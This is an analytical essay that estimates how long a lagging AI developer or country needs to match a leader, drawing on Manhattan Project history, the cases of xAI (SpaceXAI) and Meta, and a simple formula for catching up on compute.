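Once a follower has committed its money, the time it needs depends on whether anyone knows what to spend it on. In 2020, Levin and Maas described a research problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on all of them at once. A problem with a known route to a solution has a large surface area, so extra money speeds up the work. They used DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative as an example of starting too early. No one knew how to build an atomic bomb in 1932, but by 1942 officials could assign isotope separation, reactors and bomb design to different groups at once.

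Levin and Maas call the period after such a change a "runway", during which a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could reach in several years a goal that would otherwise take more than a decade. They thought AI had probably not reached its runway to AGI. Their main evidence was that no AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion on research and development. Those companies would presumably have been funding AGI if anyone had a convincing plan for it. Levin and Maas estimated that a Manhattan-sized program would cost about $80 billion a year, which they considered more than private firms could afford.

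### Whether AI now has a known route

Levin and Maas listed six signs that a problem has become divisible:

- researchers can name the separate problems that remain
- they know roughly how much progress a given amount of resources buys
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent
- several approaches are available to try in parallel
- experiments give quick results
- companies and governments start to behave as if the goal is within reach

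Most of these signs are easier to find in 2026 than in 2020. Company behavior has changed the most. Five American companies are on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, ten times the amount that Levin and Maas thought only a few governments could afford. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, the companies have probably found something useful to do with the money.

Spending is imperfect evidence, though. Some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing, and a company can profit from today's models without knowing how to build AGI. Telecommunications firms also invested heavily in the late 1990s, and much of the fiber they laid sat unused for years.

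Developers' descriptions of their own improvements are better evidence. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes the model's gains to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. The company also used harder tasks, many of which take hours. By its own figures, the new model scored 38 percent on a test of long computer tasks, up from 20.3 percent for the previous model, released about six weeks earlier. Other teams can copy this approach, and it seems to need compute more than new theory.

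Developers can also try several approaches at once. In April 2026 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, said it was training seven models at the same time in its Colossus 2 data center, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

The other signs are mixed. Researchers can forecast fairly well how much better a model will predict text with more compute and data, but they are much worse at forecasting when it will master a particular kind of work. Feedback is slow when each practice task takes hours. And AGI still has no test as clear as a nuclear explosion or a landing on the Moon.

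Uncertainty about AGI matters less for a follower than it may seem, because a follower trying to match an existing model knows that the model is possible and roughly how developers make such models. The remaining unknown is how to improve on the best current models, which the leader doesn't know either.

### xAI from founding to frontier

Musk founded xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company started without models, chips or customers, but it had about a dozen experienced researchers and access to a lot of money, and Musk could approve large purchases himself.

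In 2024, xAI built its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, in about four months. It used an existing factory building and brought in mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. Much of the speed therefore came from converting a building and buying equipment that suppliers could deliver quickly. However, xAI started training models on Colossus about 16 months after the company was founded.

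| Date | Result | Time since founding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First Grok model | 8 months |
| July 2024 | Colossus starts training | 1 year 4 months |
| February 2025 | Grok 3, the first major model from Colossus | 1 year 11 months |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 leads several public tests | 2 years 4 months |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 years 5 months |
| October 2026 | No Grok model in the top six of a revised index | 3 years 7 months |

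xAI needed less than two and a half years to reach the frontier, but it then fell behind. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives that model 61 points on an index that combines several tests, 23 more than the older Grok 4.3. Only Anthropic's models scored higher. Eleven weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, introduced a new version of the index. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and a Google model came next. The fall in Grok's rank partly reflects the new tests, but rivals had also released better models in the meantime.

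A chip shortage does not seem to have caused the company's difficulties since 2025. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the Memphis campus had 670,000 AI chips by September 2026 and had cost about $48.7 billion. 新智元 reports that the company's rental agreement with Anthropic covers about 325,000 chips, almost half the campus total if both figures cover the same buildings.

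Colossus 1 had proved hard for its owner to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that engineers ran into delays when they tried to link the site with two others more than ten miles away. Colossus 1 also had aging network equipment and several generations of chips, while the newer sites use a single generation. These problems made the fastest-built data center in the industry a poor fit for the larger system its owner wanted two years later.

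Software took time as well. Musk said his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the programs that train and run the company's models, according to 新智元. He had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In September he set a goal of joining the industry's leaders within six months, according to IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026). In November he conceded that Grok 4.8, then in testing, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and said Grok 5 might surpass it in two or three months. Grok 5 had still not appeared in early December.

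### Meta's larger budget

Meta spent more than xAI but at first got less in return. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would have about 350,000 H100 chips by the end of the year, several times as many as xAI's Colossus had when it opened. Meta also had a large research staff and years of experience. Its Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, came close to the best models then available.

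Meta's next generation of models, Llama 4, disappointed many users in April 2025, and the company postponed the largest version. xAI released Grok 4 in July. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, although much of that supported its advertising business and social networks. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for just under half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new AI laboratory.

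Meta has since recovered, at least on some measures. In late November 2026, its Muse Wonder model was fourth on Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). It had 1,511 points, and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527. By the standard rating formula, a 16-point gap means that users would prefer the leader's answer about 52 percent of the time. But no Meta model was in the top six of Artificial Analysis's October index.

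Meta took about 17 months from its reorganization to reach that position, even though it already had the chips, buildings and money. A follower may therefore need a year or more to change how its people work, and buying more hardware would not necessarily shorten that time.

### Adding up the time

A simple estimate adds three parts:

Time from alarm to matching the leader = decision delay + slowest input + time to learn to use it

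The follower can order chips, build sites, arrange power and hire staff at the same time, so only the slowest of these affects the total. Suppose a government argues for nine months before committing its money. Chips then take 24 months to arrive, power takes 18, and hiring takes 12. Once the chips arrive, the staff need another nine months to produce a competitive model. The total is 9 + 24 + 9 = 42 months.

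The parts can overlap. If the follower rents some chips during the wait, its staff can practice on smaller models and may need only a few months once the full system is ready. xAI released its first models before Colossus existed, which probably helped it release Grok 3 about seven months after the data center began training.

xAI also had almost no decision delay, since its founder had already decided to compete when he created it. A national program would be unlikely to start so quickly, and a company with an unconvinced board might not start at all.

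### When a follower's compute would catch up

For most AI followers the slowest input is likely to be compute, because memory suppliers have sold out and grid connections can take years. While a follower waits for chips, the leader keeps adding its own. The time until they have equal compute is:

*t* = ln(1 / (*f* × *k*)) / ln(*h* / *g*)

Here *t* is the number of years the follower needs to match the leader's compute, *f* is the follower's starting compute as a fraction of the leader's, and *k* is the multiple the follower gains by redirecting chips from other work. Each year, the follower's compute grows by a factor of *h* and the leader's by a factor of *g*. If the leader starts with 1 unit, it has *g*^*t* after *t* years, while the follower has *f* × *k* × *h*^*t*. Setting these two totals equal gives the formula.

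Suppose the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute (*f* = 0.25), doubles it by redirecting (*k* = 2), and faces a leader that triples its compute every year (*g* = 3). These inputs are illustrative. The last column shows what happens if the leader also doubles its compute by redirecting.

| Follower's yearly growth (*h*) | Years to equal compute | If the leader redirects too |
|---|---|---|
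| 6-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 3.5-fold | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 3-fold or less | Never | Never |

The result depends heavily on growth rates. A follower whose compute grows 3.5-fold a year needs almost twice as long as one whose compute grows fourfold, and analysts rarely know a developer's future growth that precisely. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, a follower growing sixfold would need 1.7 years, and one growing fourfold would never catch up if both rates continued. A financial crisis or a shortage of electricity could slow the leader and let the follower close the gap.

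The one-year case is also harder than it looks because the follower must buy more new chips than the leader that year, probably from the same suppliers. If the leader starts with 100,000 chips and triples them, it has to install 200,000 more. The follower starts with 25,000, takes another 25,000 from other work, and then has to install 250,000 to match the leader's 300,000.

A larger starting gap lengthens the estimate. If China starts with a ninth of American compute, as Parrack estimates, and the other inputs stay the same, it would need just over two years at sixfold growth and more than five years at fourfold growth. It would also have to buy or make the chips despite export controls.

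Delay sets the follower back by more than the time spent debating. Suppose that during a six-month debate, the follower's compute grows at a rate of twofold a year while the leader's grows at threefold. The follower's compute falls from 25 percent of the leader's to about 20 percent. If it then grows fourfold a year, the follower needs 3.1 years to catch up instead of 2.4. Including the six months of debate, it catches up more than 14 months later than it would have without the delay.

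The formula also assumes that nobody interferes. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. A follower that had to hide or protect its data centers could easily grow more slowly than its budget would allow.

### Equal compute and unequal models

Two developers with the same number of chips may produce very different models, because one may have better training methods, better data or fewer failed runs. If the leader gets twice as much out of each chip, the follower needs twice as much compute to match it. In that case, the last column of the table gives the better estimate.

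Poor efficiency can also cancel a large advantage in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory had about two-thirds more compute than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, but that difference would have been a poor guide to which company would have the better model the following summer.

Capability is harder to measure than compute, so when a follower catches up depends on the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked that model first overall, but it scored below Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7 on long office tasks. By mid-November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top three places, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A company that had matched the leader in October would have had a new model to match within weeks.

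Public tests can make followers look closer to the leader than they are. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, it based 60 percent of the score on private questions or answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) widened from 3 points to 12. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, though the revision also changed the mix of tasks. Anyone estimating mobilization time should state which test they used, along with the start and end dates.

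### Too few cases

Many scholars doubt that we can learn much about AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI policy. In these works, some scholars warn that nuclear weapons are a single case, with biased records and no way to know how events might otherwise have gone. Others point out that AI is software, it advances faster and private companies control it.

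Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful despite these differences. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two to be closely alike.

The Manhattan Project took two years and seven months, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to an AI project, because a duration carries over only between projects that closely resemble each other. It is safer to take the list of steps from history and the time for each step from the AI industry. The precedents are good evidence that decisions, physical equipment and practice all take time, but they can't be used to estimate how long a memory factory takes to expand.

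Recent AI followers are more comparable cases, but they are also subject to selection bias. xAI is famous because it caught up. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, but nine months later Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

### Software that followers can copy

A trained model is a file. At one byte per number, a model with six trillion numbers takes up six terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A thief could copy it in days, even if the developer spent years producing it. Atomic spies could not do the equivalent, because the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium.

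Developers also publish some models voluntarily. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available. Once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

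This objection is correct about first output. If the goal is one working copy of an existing model, the industrial precedents could overestimate the time by years. They are more useful for estimating how long it takes to reach output at scale. A stolen model spares the follower one training run and can reveal something about the leader's methods, but the follower still needs chips to run it for millions of users or thousands of researchers, and more chips to train its successor.

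AI ideas may leak even if developers keep their files secure. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that key ideas would escape even if developers matched the security at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. If so, a follower should catch up on methods fairly soon but could lag in hardware for much longer.

### Private companies and public goals

In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) contrasts the Manhattan Project, whose only customer was also its owner, with AI, where private companies hold most of the talent, intellectual property and investment. Poneman notes that these companies were already mobilizing huge resources to compete for customers.

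The historian Adam Tooze thinks finance makes the cases fundamentally different. In *Against historic normalization*, he repeats a colleague's observation that canceling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom might (Tooze, 2026). This suggests that a leader is unlikely to slow down by choice, so a follower should not assume a low *g*. It also means that a loss of investor confidence could slow leaders and followers at the same time, a risk the wartime programs did not face.

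Private ownership of AI is less of a break with the 1940s munitions buildup, in which companies ran most of the new plants. Militaries have also long relied on private suppliers for steel, electricity and computers, without governments taking over those industries. A government might treat AI the same way and act mainly as a large customer. In that case, the estimate would be of how long a company, rather than a country, would need to catch up.

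Gibbons argued in September 2026 that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but still finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others may later use to cause great harm. This concentration of power also affects how long mobilization takes. An owner like Musk can shorten the decision delay by committing billions of dollars in days, but he can also rent his chips to a competitor if that pays better than training his own model.

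### A goal that keeps moving

A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, simple one changes how other countries treat it. AI Frontiers argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous, so no single date marks a follower's success.

This is a good reason to estimate two durations instead of one. The catch-up formula gives the time to match a leader that keeps growing. The time to reach the leader's compute on the starting date is shorter:

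*t* = ln(1 / (*f* × *k*)) / ln(*h*)

From the same starting position, a follower that triples its compute every year reaches the leader's original level in about seven and a half months. Because the leader's compute is also tripling, the follower stays that far behind. This lag may be acceptable if the follower only needs a certain level of AI, such as enough to find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, but it may not be in a contest where the better system wins.

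### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI leader may improve faster by using its best model, because AI models can write software, run experiments and suggest new training methods. The weapons made in wartime factories did not help engineers design better factories. Machine tools are perhaps the nearest wartime parallel, because manufacturers used them to make more machine tools, but people still had to think of the improvements.

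The effect could be large enough to change who catches up. Suppose better methods let both developers get three times as much from each chip every year. Their gains cancel out, and the catch-up formula still works. Now suppose that AI assistance raises the leader's yearly gain to fourfold while the follower's stays at threefold. Multiplying each side's growth in compute by its gain from better methods gives:

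*t* = ln(1 / (*f* × *k*)) / ln((*h* × 3) / (*g* × 4))

With *h* = 4 and *g* = 3, both sides improve twelvefold a year, so a follower that would have caught up in 2.4 years never catches up. With sixfold growth in compute, the follower still catches up, but it takes 1.7 years instead of one.

A follower might get much of the same help with research by renting the leader's model or downloading a slightly older one. The leader would have the greatest advantage if it kept its best models for its own researchers, and outsiders would then also underestimate the gap. Faster research would not immediately produce more memory chips or power stations, so the time to obtain hardware should change less than the time to learn how to use it.

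A discovery could also favor the follower. Levin and Maas considered the possibility that AGI depends on one last idea that takes almost no resources to apply. A developer with a quarter of the leader's chips might have that idea first, or hear about it soon after the leader found it. The years spent trying to match the leader's compute would then have been mostly unnecessary.
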